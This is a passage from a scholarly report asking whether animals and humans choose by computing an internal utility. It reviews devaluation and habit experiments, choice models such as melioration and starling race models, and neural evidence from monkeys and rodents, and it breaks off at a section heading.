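Even a rat that responds to devaluation may not have a single value for the food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. They then made each rat ill once, either straight after a session with the sugar or six hours later. In a test the next day, the rats made ill straight away did less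 of the second action than the others, but just as much of the first. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again after the illness made rats do less of the first action but did not affect the second.

If one stored value for sugar drove both actions, the illness should have reduced both. Balleine and colleagues conclude that different processes control the two actions. A defender of substantive utility could accept this and say that a rat has several values for sugar, which it updates at different times. But that is quite different from a single utility function driving everything the rat does.

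### Looking for habits in people

The best-known demonstration of the training effect in people is a 2009 experiment by Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues. Participants spent either one day or three learning to press keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Those who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterwards, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

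de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to find such an effect, including two close copies of Tricomi's experiment. None succeeded. In one of the other three, 74 students learned to avoid electric shocks to each wrist by pressing a left or a right pedal. Some had two practice trials for each signal and others had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the students they had done so, and watched whether they still pressed the pedal for that wrist. Longer training made them no more likely to press it.

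Thirty-three trials is far less practice than people get from driving the same way to work for years. But two larger studies with three days of training, by Eva Pool and colleagues and by Rani Gera and colleagues, also failed to reproduce Tricomi's result. In both, many participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack whether they had trained for one day or three. Pool's group suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that one day is enough.

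*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests instead that these people still wanted the snack. They did not have to eat it during the test, so they could have been saving it for later, or they might have stopped eating before they were full. To rule this out, the researchers used money instead of food and changed one of the two outcomes from a gain to a loss. Among 107 students, three days of training again produced no more habitual pressing than one day, and most students now adjusted to the change. Those who kept pressing had often misunderstood the instructions.

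Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the two earlier studies and found that the less the meal had put people off the snack, the more they kept pressing. They hadn't planned this reanalysis, so it deserves a little less weight than their main result. But the explanation seems right, and it shows how easily a maximiser can look like a creature of habit when the experimenter misunderstands the options, in this case by treating wanting a snack now and wanting one to take home as the same thing.

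The other standard test for habits makes pressing prevent a reward instead of producing one. Rats with long training sometimes keep pressing anyway. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that the degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans.

People do not always appear to compare values. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe experiments in which people responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly, but chose according to their goals when they had more time. Devaluation may also need to be strong to have much effect. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which a cue prompts people to respond for a particular reward. Weak devaluation, such as eating some of the reward beforehand, did not change the cue's effect, but strong devaluation greatly disrupted it.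 A fixed list of responses would not explain this difference, because the responses would stay the same however bad the food became.

### Habits without values

A creature that ignores devaluation might still be comparing stored values, if they are values of actions and not of foods. Suppose a rat stores a number V for pressing the lever. Each time it presses and gets a reward r, it moves V a tenth of the way towards r:

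V becomes V + 0.1 × (r − V)

If every press earns a reward of 1, V gets close to 1 after long training. If the food then makes the rat sick in its home cage, V doesn't change, because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since. As *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains, a system that stores values this way needs little computation but can't adjust to a change until it has experienced the consequences of acting as before. Many researchers have modelled habits this way.

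Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, propose that habits need no values at all. In their model, an action becomes stronger when the animal performs it and weaker when it does something else, regardless of what happens next. If H is the strength of the habit of pressing, and a press moves it a tenth of the way towards 1, then after each press

H becomes H + 0.1 × (1 − H).

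After 10 presses in a row H is about 0.65, and after 50 it is above 0.99. The formula for H is the same as the one for V, with 1 in place of the reward. If every press earns a reward of 1, the two numbers therefore grow identically, although V measures how rewarding pressing has been and H measures only how often the rat has pressed.

To separate them, we have to vary repetition without varying reward. Suppose a rat has two levers that each give a reward of 0.5 per press, and the experimenter arranges for it to press the left lever four times as often as the right. Both stored values will settle at 0.5, so a rat that compares them should have no preference. The habit strengths will settle around 0.8 for the left and 0.2 for the right, so a rat that acts on habit should choose the left lever.

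Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, did something similar with people, using two tasks that varied how often participants performed a response independently of its value. The more often participants had made a choice in training, the stronger their habit of making it in the test. This kind of habit was largely unrelated to the kind that researchers measure through value. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) also reports that models with a habit strength based on repetition fitted people's choices best when they had only 600 milliseconds to respond. But at least half of the participants seemed to adjust how much the habit influenced them, depending on whether it helped with the current goal.

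Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's model still uses values, because an animal influenced only by repetition would get stuck with whatever it happened to do first. It includes a goal-directed part and a part that sets how much influence each of the others has. The goal-directed part has less influence when pressing has little effect on how much food arrives, which is how the model explains why habits form faster on interval schedules. Adams's rats with the free food look harder to explain, since they ignored devaluation without the extra practice.

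If the model is right, the value of food can cause a habit to start but not to continue. An animal acting purely on habit would press just as often however far we lowered the value of the pellets. So substantive utility may drive a rat's pressing in the first week but not in the fifth.

### Random and stubborn shoppers

Economists who study a market as a whole may be unable to tell what mechanism its buyers use. Becker's 1962 paper, *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, considers inert buyers as well as random ones. Inert buyers keep buying what they bought before for as long as they can afford it.

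Suppose steak and fish each cost $1 a pound, and many shoppers each spend $10 on the two, with their choices spread evenly from all fish to all steak. They buy 5 pounds of steak on average. The price of steak then rises to $2, and everyone's budget rises to $15, which is just enough to buy 5 pounds of each.

If the shoppers choose at random, they still spend an average of half their money, $7.50, on steak, which buys 3.75 pounds. If they are inert, those who used to buy 5 pounds of steak or less can still afford their usual basket, so they keep buying it. The others can't afford theirs. If they keep buying the same amount of fish and spend the rest on steak, their average falls from 7.5 pounds of steak to 6.25. The average over all the inert shoppers falls from 5 pounds to about 4.4.

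So demand for steak falls when its relative price rises, even though nobody has compared steak with fish, because households can no longer afford some of the baskets they could buy before. Becker welcomed this result because it meant that the theory of markets could still hold if households turned out to be irrational. But it also makes it harder to use market demand as evidence about what goes on in people's heads.

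Utility maximisers can match the random crowd exactly. A shopper whose utility is pounds of steak multiplied by pounds of fish always spends half her budget on each. A crowd of such shoppers also goes from an average of 5 pounds to 3.75, and it would buy the same total as the random crowd at any other prices. We can tell the crowds apart only by looking at individuals. At the new prices, each maximiser buys exactly 3.75 pounds, while the random shoppers buy anything from 0 to 7.5.

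### Following the better return

The psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed a mechanism called melioration, in which an agent compares what each option currently yields and shifts towards the better one. If option A always yields 7 and option B always yields 5, the agent ends up choosing A, as a maximiser would.

The two mechanisms lead to different choices when what an option pays depends on how often one has chosen it recently. Suppose A pays 7 − 5x and B pays 5 − 5x, where x is the share of recent choices that went to A. Someone who has been choosing only B gets 5 each time and sees that A would pay 7, so she switches. As she chooses A more often, both payments fall, but A always pays 2 more than B, so she ends up choosing A every time and getting only 2. Her average payment is 5 − 3x, so she would have done best by always choosing B.

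In *Utility Maximization and Melioration* (1993), Herrnstein, George Loewenstein and colleagues report experiments with choices of this kind, in which participants' earlier choices affected what the options paid. Participants often fell well short of the highest total, in the direction that melioration predicts. The researchers call the neglected effect an internality, by analogy with the harm a polluting factory does to its neighbours, except that here the harm falls later on the person who caused it.

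A utility function will fit the meliorator too, because at every step she picks the option with the higher current payment. She chooses exactly like someone who understands the whole arrangement but doesn't care at all about the future. We could tell the two apart by explaining how the payments work. She should switch to B if she had failed to notice the effect of her own choices, but not if she doesn't care about the future.

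Melioration is an alternative to the claim that the quantity someone compares is the one economists say she maximises. It still involves comparing quantities, so it doesn't replace inner values in the way a fixed list does.

### Starlings that may not compare

Alex Kacelnik and his colleagues have argued that a starling choosing between two foods may not compare them. Wild starlings mostly come across food one item at a time, so they need a way of deciding how eagerly to go for the item in front of them. If two items appear together, each may trigger its own response, and the bird takes whichever food it responds to first.

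Suppose a starling takes 1, 2 or 3 seconds to respond when it sees only food A, and 2, 3 or 4 seconds when it sees only food B, with each time equally likely. If both foods appear, the two response times are independent, and the bird takes the food with the shorter time, with a coin toss to settle ties, it will take A about 78 per cent of the time. We can calculate this from its responses to each food alone, without giving it a choice.

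Martin Shapiro, Steven Siller and Kacelnik tested this idea in 2008 by giving starlings options that differed in the amount of food and the wait for it. They could predict how strongly the starlings preferred one option to another from how quickly the birds responded to each option on its own.

The model also predicts that adding a second food can only shorten the bird's average response time. The responses to the two foods race, so when one is slow, the other may still be quick. In the example, the bird takes 2 seconds on average when it sees only A and about 1.9 when it sees both. If the bird had to compare the foods, we might expect it to take longer to choose between them than to respond to one alone. Later experiments by Kacelnik's group have generally found that starlings respond no more slowly when they have a choice.

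It isn't clear whether this counts against substantive utility. Something in the bird makes it respond faster to better food, and this determines which food it gets without a separate step of comparing the foods. If a single quantity sets the speed of every response, and changing that quantity would change the bird's choices, then it plays most of the role that Robson and Robalino give to utility. If each food instead has its own reflex with its own typical speed, there is no such quantity.

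### Adaptations and goals

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argue that organisms carry out adaptations rather than pursue fitness. An adaptation is a mechanism that exists because it helped ancestors reproduce, and it keeps working the same way when it no longer helps. For example, a taste for sugar led our ancestors to ripe fruit and now leads people to fizzy drinks, which someone trying to maximise her number of descendants would have given up.

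The modern diet resembles a large-scale devaluation experiment. The environment has changed, so sweet food no longer does much for reproduction, but people still choose it, just as the rats with long training still pressed for pellets that made them sick. People's diets show that reproductive success isn't guiding them, in the same way that the rats' behaviour showed that the value of the pellets wasn't guiding them.

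But either kind of mechanism could produce a taste for sugar. A person could place a high value on sweetness and weigh it against price, effort and the state of her teeth, or she could have a set of responses to particular foods. Tooby and Cosmides think that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms, much like the collection Vromen proposed, but the distinction between carrying out adaptations and pursuing fitness doesn't depend on that. The forager that inherits a utility function for food and maximises it is also carrying out an adaptation. Their argument therefore counts against treating fitness as a motive, which Robson and Gintis don't do, and leaves open whether utility is one.

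### The same behaviour with opposite goals

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask whether one can work out what people want from what they do, without assuming that they are rational. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents its goals, and a planner, which turns goals into behaviour. Many different pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour, which makes it difficult to infer the goals.

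A diner who always orders steak when she could have fish might like steak and choose what she likes best. She might hate steak and choose what she likes least. Or she might not care what she eats and follow a rule to order steak. We can pick any goal and find some decision procedure that turns it into her behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help us rule out a diner who hates steak and always picks what she hates, even though most people would call that explanation absurdly complicated. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that expresses it. No pair of a planner and a reward function that produces all of the diner's behaviour can be much shorter than the shortest program that does so, because running the planner on the reward function is itself a way to produce her behaviour.

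In one pair, she has no goals and the planner simply contains the program for her behaviour. This pair is only a few lines longer than the program, so it is almost as simple as a pair can be. Another equally simple pair makes her a perfect maximiser whose only goal is to do exactly what the program would have her do, which is the recipe with the 1s and 0s in another form. We can also take the sensible explanation, whatever it is, and put a minus sign in front of her goals and another in the planner, which adds almost nothing to its length. A sensible explanation has to specify which of her choices are mistakes, so it may well be longer than the first two pairs.

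The result covers everything an agent would do in any situation, so observing more behaviour of the same kind won't distinguish the mechanisms. A rat that stops pressing for the sickening food could have a rule to press less after this sort of illness. Researchers reject that explanation because they assume that illness makes food less attractive and that rats have no special rule for lithium chloride. Both assumptions are very reasonable, and the rats' refusal to eat the pellets supports them, but they are about rats in particular and don't follow from a general preference for simplicity.

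Some of the ambiguity doesn't matter if we're asking about mechanisms. A brain that gives steak a 7 and picks the highest number could be physically identical to one that gives it a −7 and picks the lowest, since the sign may only be our way of labelling the same activity. The diner who follows a rule is physically different, because she has no quantity in her head that we could change to make her order the fish.

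### Evidence that separates the mechanisms

With reasonable assumptions about what the agent can detect and remember, the simplest versions of these mechanisms make different predictions:

| How the agent chooses | If a food becomes sickening elsewhere | If it has practised one action more, for the same reward | If a second option appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares values of foods | Avoids it at once | No preference | Usually slower |
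| Compares stored values of actions | Pursues it until the action brings bad food | No preference | Usually slower |
| Repeats what it has done most | Keeps pursuing it | Prefers the practised action | Depends on the details |
| Takes whichever food it responds to first | Avoids it if illness slows the response | Prefers it if practice speeds the response | No slower, often faster |
| Follows a fixed list | Keeps pursuing it | No preference | Depends on how it uses the list |

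Situations that neither the agent nor its ancestors have met are especially useful for testing whether the agent relies on an inherited list of responses, because a list would contain the right response only by coincidence. If we estimate a forager's values from some of its choices and use them to predict how it trades off new combinations of quantity, distance and risk, each correct prediction makes an inherited list less plausible. Stored values of actions are also a poor explanation for these choices, because the forager has no experience of the new actions.

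Mistakes can also provide evidence about the mechanism. An agent that compares noisy values should make most of its mistakes when the options are nearly equal, and hardly any when one is much better. An agent whose responses race each other should show the same pattern, so we need response times as well as mistakes to tell the two apart. Mistakes that come from habit look different. Nelson quotes a man who was on his way through the back porch to get his car out, but stopped to put on his boots and gardening jacket as if to work in the garden. He did what he usually did in that place, rather than misjudging two options of similar value.

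Making a food sickening is an imprecise intervention because it changes how the food tastes, what the animal remembers and perhaps how the animal feels about the whole situation. Any of these could affect its choice. If the standard is to change one internal state and nothing else, a researcher would have to find the stored quantity and change it directly to show that it causes the choice.

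## Whether the brain computes utility

If the brain computes utility in the substantive sense, some neural activity should pass three tests. It should track value across different kinds of goods, so that a little of something the animal loves produces the same activity as a lot of something it merely likes. It should come before the choice. And changing the activity should change the choice in the way the change in value predicts. Recording from neurons can settle only the first two.

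Orderly choices are not enough to pass these tests. Spurrett (2014), in *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims*, points out that researchers use the phrase "common currency" for two things. The biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston meant a scale of fitness on which a scientist can compare the costs and benefits of behaviour, whether or not the animal represents that scale. Shizgal and Conover meant a quantity inside the rat. They inferred it from their finding that rats valued a tasty reward combined with brain stimulation at roughly the sum of the values of the two.

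We would expect additive choices if a rat used a single scale, but two separate systems might also produce them by pushing the rat towards the same lever, with their effects adding up only when it moves. Spurrett notes that people dispute every general argument for an inner currency, including the claim that neuroscientists have observed one at work.

### Neurons that track value

In 1999, Michael Platt and Paul Glimcher made an early attempt to observe utility in the brain. *The utility of goods or actions* (Petracca 2022) explains that their monkeys chose between drops of juice by moving their eyes. The researchers recorded from the lateral intraparietal area, a region towards the back of the brain involved in eye movements. Each neuron there responds to one part of the visual scene. The neurons' firing varied with both the size and the probability of the reward.

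That is roughly what expected utility requires. But the study varied how much juice the monkeys could expect, which doesn't show how they would compare different goods. The timing is also hard to interpret, because a neuron in this area might fire more when the monkey pays attention to a place or prepares to look at it. In 2004 Michael Dorris and Glimcher found that the signals reflect relative value. If looking left is worth 3 and looking right is worth 1, the relative value of looking left is 3/4, and it stays the same if both rewards double. Relative value is enough for choosing between left and right, but it doesn't record how good either reward is.

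Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, compared different goods. They offered monkeys two kinds of juice in varying amounts and recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. Suppose a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple juice. One drop of grape is then worth three of apple to that monkey, and we can look for neurons that follow this exchange rate. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found three groups:

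- Offer value neurons track the value of one juice on offer, such as apple, whichever juice the monkey chooses.
- Chosen value neurons track the value of whatever the monkey chooses, so they fire equally for one drop of grape and three of apple.
- Chosen juice neurons show which juice the monkey chooses, regardless of the amount.

The signals didn't depend on where the juices appeared or which movement the monkey had to make to get them. In a follow-up, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007) found that the signal for a juice also stayed the same when the alternative changed. This could help explain transitive choices. If grape is worth 3, apple 1 and water 0.5 whatever the alternative, the monkey's preferences can't form a circle.

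The chosen value neurons track value across goods very well, but they can't explain why the monkey chose grape, because their firing depends on that choice. The offer value neurons are better candidates for a cause. But each tracks the value of only one juice, so together they represent utility only if neurons for different juices use the same scale and something compares their signals.

These neurons could be responding to taste or volume instead of value. In *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021) addressed this by letting monkeys choose between pairs of rewards until they had tired of some more than others. As the monkeys' choices shifted away from those rewards, the responses of orbitofrontal neurons changed too. Since the rewards had not changed, the responses must have depended on something about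 the monkey.

The mistakes animals make when choosing also fit the idea that the brain computes utility. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* reports that monkeys chose less accurately when two juices appeared in sequence than when they appeared together, and that neural signals of the offers' values were weaker in the sequential trials. The weaker signals may have caused the mistakes, although a lapse of attention could have caused both the weaker signals and the mistakes.

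### Why dopamine bursts come too late

In *Dopamine reward prediction error responses reflect marginal utility*, Stauffer, Lak and Schultz (2014) measured the shape of two monkeys' utility functions and looked for the same shape in the brain. The monkeys chose between a certain amount of juice and a gamble with equal chances of two other amounts. The researchers varied the certain amount to find where each monkey was indifferent between the two options. If no juice has a utility of 0 and the largest amount has a utility of 1, the certain amount that matches an even gamble between them has a utility of 0.5. Further gambles fill in the rest of the curve.

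Both curves were S-shaped, so the monkeys liked risk when the amounts were small and avoided it when they were large. The curves also predicted the monkeys' choices in new gambles. The researchers then gave the monkeys unexpected juice and recorded from neurons that release dopamine. According to Robson and Robalino, the firing rates were quantitatively similar to the utilities. They conclude that utility is "directly represented in the brain and apparently drives choice".

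The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion much better than the second. Dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Suppose 3, 6, 9 and 12 units of juice have utilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 1. A monkey facing an even gamble between 3 and 6 units expects a utility of 0.3, so getting 6 exceeds its expectation by 0.2. With a gamble between 9 and 12 units, it expects 0.95, so getting 12 exceeds its expectation by only 0.05. Both times the monkey gets 1.5 units more than the gamble's average, but if the response reflects utility, it should be four times as large for the gamble with smaller amounts. Stauffer and colleagues found that the responses depended on the steepness of the utility curve.

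This is good evidence that dopamine neurons register rewards on a scale of utility rather than volume. But the burst comes when the juice arrives, after the monkey has chosen, so it can't have caused that choice. The burst also can't simply be the value of the juice, because a reward that the monkey fully expects produces little or no burst, even though the monkey would choose it again.

The dopamine burst could still affect later choices by teaching the monkey what to expect. In the last section, a rat learned by moving a stored value a tenth of the way towards each reward. If the stored value is 0.5 and the reward has a utility of 0.9, the surprise is 0.4 and the stored value rises to 0.54. The burst could signal the 0.4. Stauffer and colleagues found that the recorded responses were enough to train learning models that predicted the monkeys' expected utilities. On this account, dopamine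 helps to set the value that drives choice, but we still need to find that value in the brain.

Dopamine neurons also respond to cues that predict rewards, and an animal can see a cue before it chooses. *Phasic dopamine signals* (Schultz, Carelli and Wightman, 2015) describes a signal that combines the amount, probability, type, risk, delay and effort involved in a reward, so it could plausibly serve as a common scale for comparing options. But a recording can't show whether the signal makes the animal more likely to choose an option or only reflects that a good option is available.

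### Wanting without liking

Neuroscientists also disagree about what dopamine is for. Wolfram Schultz emphasises its role in learning. Kent Berridge thinks it reflects wanting, and points to cases in which animals learn without it. Both could be right, since the dopamine system does many things. If Berridge is right, dopamine is closer to substantive utility than a pure teaching signal would be, because wanting something moves an animal to get it.

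Wanting differs from pleasure, however. Robson and Robalino say pleasure often seems to arise from a few small sites, scattered around the brain, that involve opioid receptors. Berridge and Morten Kringelbach have described similar brain circuits for pleasures as different as food and music, which suggests that pleasures may share a scale.

An animal could have such a scale without choosing by it. Spurrett reports that most brain scientists working on this now think wanting and liking are separate, and that only wanting is likely to make sense of behaviour as consistent with a scale of values. He also mentions mountaineers, who go to great trouble to do something quite painful. He argues that if wanting and pleasure each provided a complete scale for choosing, we would have more explanation than we need, so at most one such theory can be correct. The problem would not arise if the brain used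 one scale for some choices and another for others.

One study that Robson and Robalino cite seems to fit hedonic utility badly. Tuulari and colleagues found in 2017 that eating released the body's own opioids in people whether or not the meal tasted good. If opioids produced the pleasure of eating, we would expect the tastier meal to release more. The surge after both meals may have more to do with having eaten than with enjoying the food. Robson and Robalino are right to be more tentative about pleasure than about substantive utility.

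### Raising a monkey's values with electricity

In 2020 Sébastien Ballesta, Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues tried to directly change the values monkeys assigned to two juices. They passed small electric currents through the orbitofrontal cortex while the monkeys chose between the juices. But a current can excite the neurons for both juices, and if it raised both values equally, the choice wouldn't change.

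They got round this by using a known property of offer value neurons. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* explains that these neurons adjust to the range of values on offer, so that when the range is wide, a given change in value changes their firing less. Suppose a neuron always fires 10 more spikes per second for the best offer of its juice than for the worst. If grape offers range in value from 0 to 10 and apple offers from 0 to 4, one extra spike per second represents 1 unit of value for grape but only 0.4 for apple. A current that adds one spike per second to both neurons should therefore favour grape. For example, a monkey offered grape worth 2 and apple worth 2.5 would normally take the apple. With the current on, grape counts as 3 and apple as 2.9, so the monkey should take the grape.

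Over 96 sessions with two monkeys, a current of 50 microamps shifted choices towards the juice with the wider range, as predicted, and the shift was usually larger when the ranges differed more. In 33 cases the researchers left the electrode in place and offered the same two juices again, changing only their ranges. The shift still changed in the predicted direction, so it didn't depend on the electrode's position or the particular juices used.

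The current might instead have confused the monkeys, so that they fell back on the juice they usually chose. To check this, the researchers looked at 31 sessions in which the monkeys had chosen the two juices about equally often. The effect was larger in those sessions than overall. In a separate experiment, currents of 100 microamps or more disrupted the monkeys' valuations and made their choices more erratic.

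This comes close to the test for a cause set out at the start of this report. The current raised an internal quantity, and the monkeys' choices changed in the direction the researchers had worked out from how neurons represent value. The test is imperfect because the current would also have excited other neurons near the electrode. The correlation across sessions was also only a little over 0.3, so the ranges explain a small part of the variation. But it is hard to see why stimulating neurons unrelated to value would favour the juice with the wider range.

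Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, later found that weak stimulation could disrupt the comparison between juices while leaving the values of the offers intact. This suggests that the orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the decision as well as supplying values for it.

In WashU Medicine's announcement, Padoa-Schioppa says the same circuit is responsible whenever people choose by subjective preference, and probably helps them decide whom to marry. The experiment shows only that the circuit affects which of two juices a monkey chooses. Petracca lists several decisions that don't seem to need the orbitofrontal cortex, including habitual choices, choices between a large and a small reward, and choices based on moral values. Human brain imaging also points to a neighbouring region, the ventromedial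 prefrontal cortex, which belongs to a different network.

### Switching the region off

If values in the orbitofrontal cortex drive choice, switching the region off should disrupt choice. The results in rodents conflict:

| Study | Animal | Region switched off | Effect on choices between goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner and colleagues | Rat | Medial orbitofrontal cortex, and lateral in earlier work | None |
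| Kuwabara and colleagues | Mouse | Lateral orbital area | Large disruption |
| Gore and colleagues | Rat | Ventrolateral orbitofrontal cortex or dorsomedial striatum | Normal choice required both regions |

Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, checked that their method worked. Switching off the medial region in the same rats disrupted a different task, in which each reward takes more work than the last. Their finding of no effect on economic choice is therefore hard to dismiss as a technical failure.

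In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) offered mice different juices in varying amounts. When the researchers switched off the lateral orbital area, the rate at which the mice traded one juice for another changed erratically. In *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) found very similar activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum, which lies deeper in the brain.

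The studies differ in species, task and the exact region, any of which could explain the conflict. Gardner's rats might also have known the options well enough to choose by habit, which Petracca says doesn't require the orbitofrontal cortex. Disrupted choices are weaker evidence for utility than the shifts in the monkeys' choices. Interfering with a region can disrupt choice even if the region doesn't compute utility, just as blindfolding a diner would disrupt her choice from the menu.

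### Correlation, policies and too many utilities

Hodgson accepts none of this as evidence of utility. In *Altruism and morality* he relies on a 2010 paper by Vromen, which argued that the neural evidence is at best consistent with the predictions of expected utility theory. Hodgson adds that such consistency is weak evidence, because a utility function can be found to fit any behaviour. This is a fair criticism of the 1999 and 2005 studies he cites for the opposing view, but not of the stimulation experiments, in which researchers changed the neural activity and observed the effect on choice.

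In 2021, Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued more generally that the brain may not by default use values on a common scale to make choices. Animals may instead learn policies directly, which are tendencies to choose one thing or another in a given situation. Suppose a monkey becomes a little more likely to choose grape each time grape turns out well, and less likely each time it turns out badly. A neuron that tracks this tendency will seem to track the value of grape, because the tendency is stronger when the monkey likes grape more.

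This is a good reason not to infer values from correlations. Petracca reports a possible reply, based on Padoa-Schioppa's work, that orbitofrontal neurons can represent the value of an option the animal has never experienced. A policy could still produce a sensible choice for a new option if it depended on general features, such as the type and amount of juice. But a tendency that increases with the amount of each juice, and trades the juices off at a stable rate, is very much like a value. The stimulation results are harder to explain with a policy, because the effect of stimulation depends on the range of each juice's value.

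Fumagalli (2013), in *The Futile Search for True Utility*, doubts that economists should base their theory of decisions on any neural or psychological notion of utility. Petracca credits him with showing that neuroscience has added further versions of utility without clarifying the old ones. The evidence in this section supports this. One brain region encodes relative values, another encodes absolute values, and dopamine neurons encode surprises on a scale of utility. If a defender of substantive utility can choose whichever signal fits, her claim becomes as hard to refute as the claim that some utility function fits the diner's orders. She has to say beforehand which neurons carry utility and what will happen if someone changes their activity, as in the experiment with the juice ranges.

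But Fumagalli's conclusion is about what economists should do. Economists might have good reasons to leave neurons out of their models even if neurons encode utility, just as an engineer can design a bridge without describing its atoms.

### Does the brain value peaches or reaching for peaches?

Neuroscientists who agree that the brain computes utility have also argued over what it assigns utility to. In Petracca's example of choosing between a peach and a mango, the brain could assign values to the fruits, as Padoa-Schioppa thinks, or to the actions of grasping them, as Glimcher originally proposed.

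The orbitofrontal recordings support the view that the brain chooses between goods rather than actions, since the signals don't depend on location or movement. Damage to this region also disrupts choice more than damage to the regions that control movement. But many other regions carry value signals that do depend on the required action, and an animal has to take effort into account somewhere. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs*, tested this by varying how far monkeys had to move their eyes to get each juice. According to Petracca, they concluded that the monkeys still decided between goods, but conceded that the result depends on separating the choice from the action, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory. A monkey jumping between branches, for example, has to choose while it moves, unlike a diner who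 decides on steak long before picking up a fork.

Looking is another action that seems to affect choice. In a model by Ian Krajbich and colleagues, people gather evidence in favour of whichever option they are looking at until one option has enough. Supporters of Padoa-Schioppa's view reply that people may look longer at what they already prefer. That could explain why looking and choosing are correlated, but not why choices changed when Carrie Armel and colleagues changed where people looked in a 2008 study.

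The neuroscientist Paul Cisek thinks the brain represents goods and possible movements at the same time, and that each representation influences the other until one choice emerges. If he is right, no single quantity determines the choice. Raising the value of the mango would still make the monkey more likely to take it, so that value would be a cause of the choice. But the economist's utility function would describe the result of the whole process and might not match any one quantity within it.

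Padoa-Schioppa and his colleagues argue that selection probably favoured a brain with separate parts for choosing and moving, because each part can then be simpler. Their critics reply that selection often puts existing parts to new uses, which would explain why areas that control movement also carry values. Both arguments are reasonable, so neither settles how the brain is organised. The dispute matters less for the question of substantive utility, because a value attached to grasping a peach can drive choice just as well as one attached to the peach.

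### A scale that adapts

Robson and Robalino argue that noise limits how many levels of value neurons can distinguish. Selection should therefore favour a utility function that adjusts to the outcomes an animal usually encounters, much as we set a voltmeter to the right range to get a useful reading. If the range is too high, the needle barely moves, and if it is too low, the needle sticks at the top.

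They describe a model that they published with Whitehead in 2023. An agent chooses between two outcomes, each drawn independently from the same distribution, and selection favours choosing the larger. The agent has N thresholds, which divide the possible outcomes into N + 1 intervals, and it sees only which interval each outcome falls in. It picks correctly if the intervals differ, but if both outcomes fall in the same interval, it guesses and is wrong half the time.

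Suppose there is one threshold, and an outcome falls below it with probability p. The agent has to guess when both outcomes are below the threshold or both are above it, so the probability of a mistake is

½p² + ½(1 − p)².

This is 34 per cent if p is 0.8, and reaches its minimum of 25 per cent when p is 0.5. The threshold should therefore be at the median. With N thresholds, the best arrangement makes all the intervals equally likely. Each then has a probability of 1/(N + 1), so the chance that both outcomes fall in the same interval is also 1/(N + 1), and the chance of a mistake is half of that:

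1 ÷ (2(N + 1)).

With nine thresholds, this is 5 per cent. We can treat the number of thresholds below an outcome as its utility, which then depends on how the outcome ranks among those the agent usually meets.

The agent can find the best thresholds without knowing the distribution. Each time an outcome falls in an interval, the thresholds at both ends of the interval move a small step towards each other. A threshold therefore moves up when an outcome falls in the interval above it and down when one falls in the interval below. It stops drifting when outcomes are equally likely to fall in either interval.

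Now suppose that outcomes were evenly spread between 0 and 1, but large ones suddenly become much more common, so that the chance of an outcome below x is x⁵. Robson and Robalino simulated this change with nine thresholds. We can calculate its effects:

| | Average utility | Chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 4.5 | 5% |
| Just after the change | 7.8 | 13.7% |
| After the thresholds adjust | 4.5 | 5% |

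The model makes precise predictions about mistakes. Just after the change, the agent can't distinguish outcomes of 0.92 and 0.97, because both are above the highest threshold. Once the thresholds adjust, it always chooses correctly between them. But the lowest threshold has by then risen to about 0.63, so the agent can no longer distinguish 0.2 from 0.5, which was easy before.

Representational utility predicts none of this. An economist who uses utility only to describe choices can add random errors to the description, but the description does not imply that errors should become rarer where outcomes have become common.

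But other models of perception make the same predictions. Suppose a diner always takes the bigger steak, and her eyes become better at judging sizes she often sees. She will make the same mistakes as the agent with thresholds, although nothing in her head represents how much she wants a steak. Robson and Robalino also describe a model by Nick Netzer and colleagues that replaces the thresholds with continuous, noisy perception. Any system with limited precision would benefit from using most of it on common outcomes.

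To tell adaptive utility from adaptive perception, we would have to change the values of the options without changing the amounts offered. For example, an experimenter could let monkeys drink their fill of one juice and then keep offering the same amounts. If the monkeys' precision adjusted to the new spread of values, that would favour adaptive utility, whereas perception would be enough to explain precision that followed only the amounts.

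### When the brain undoes the adaptation

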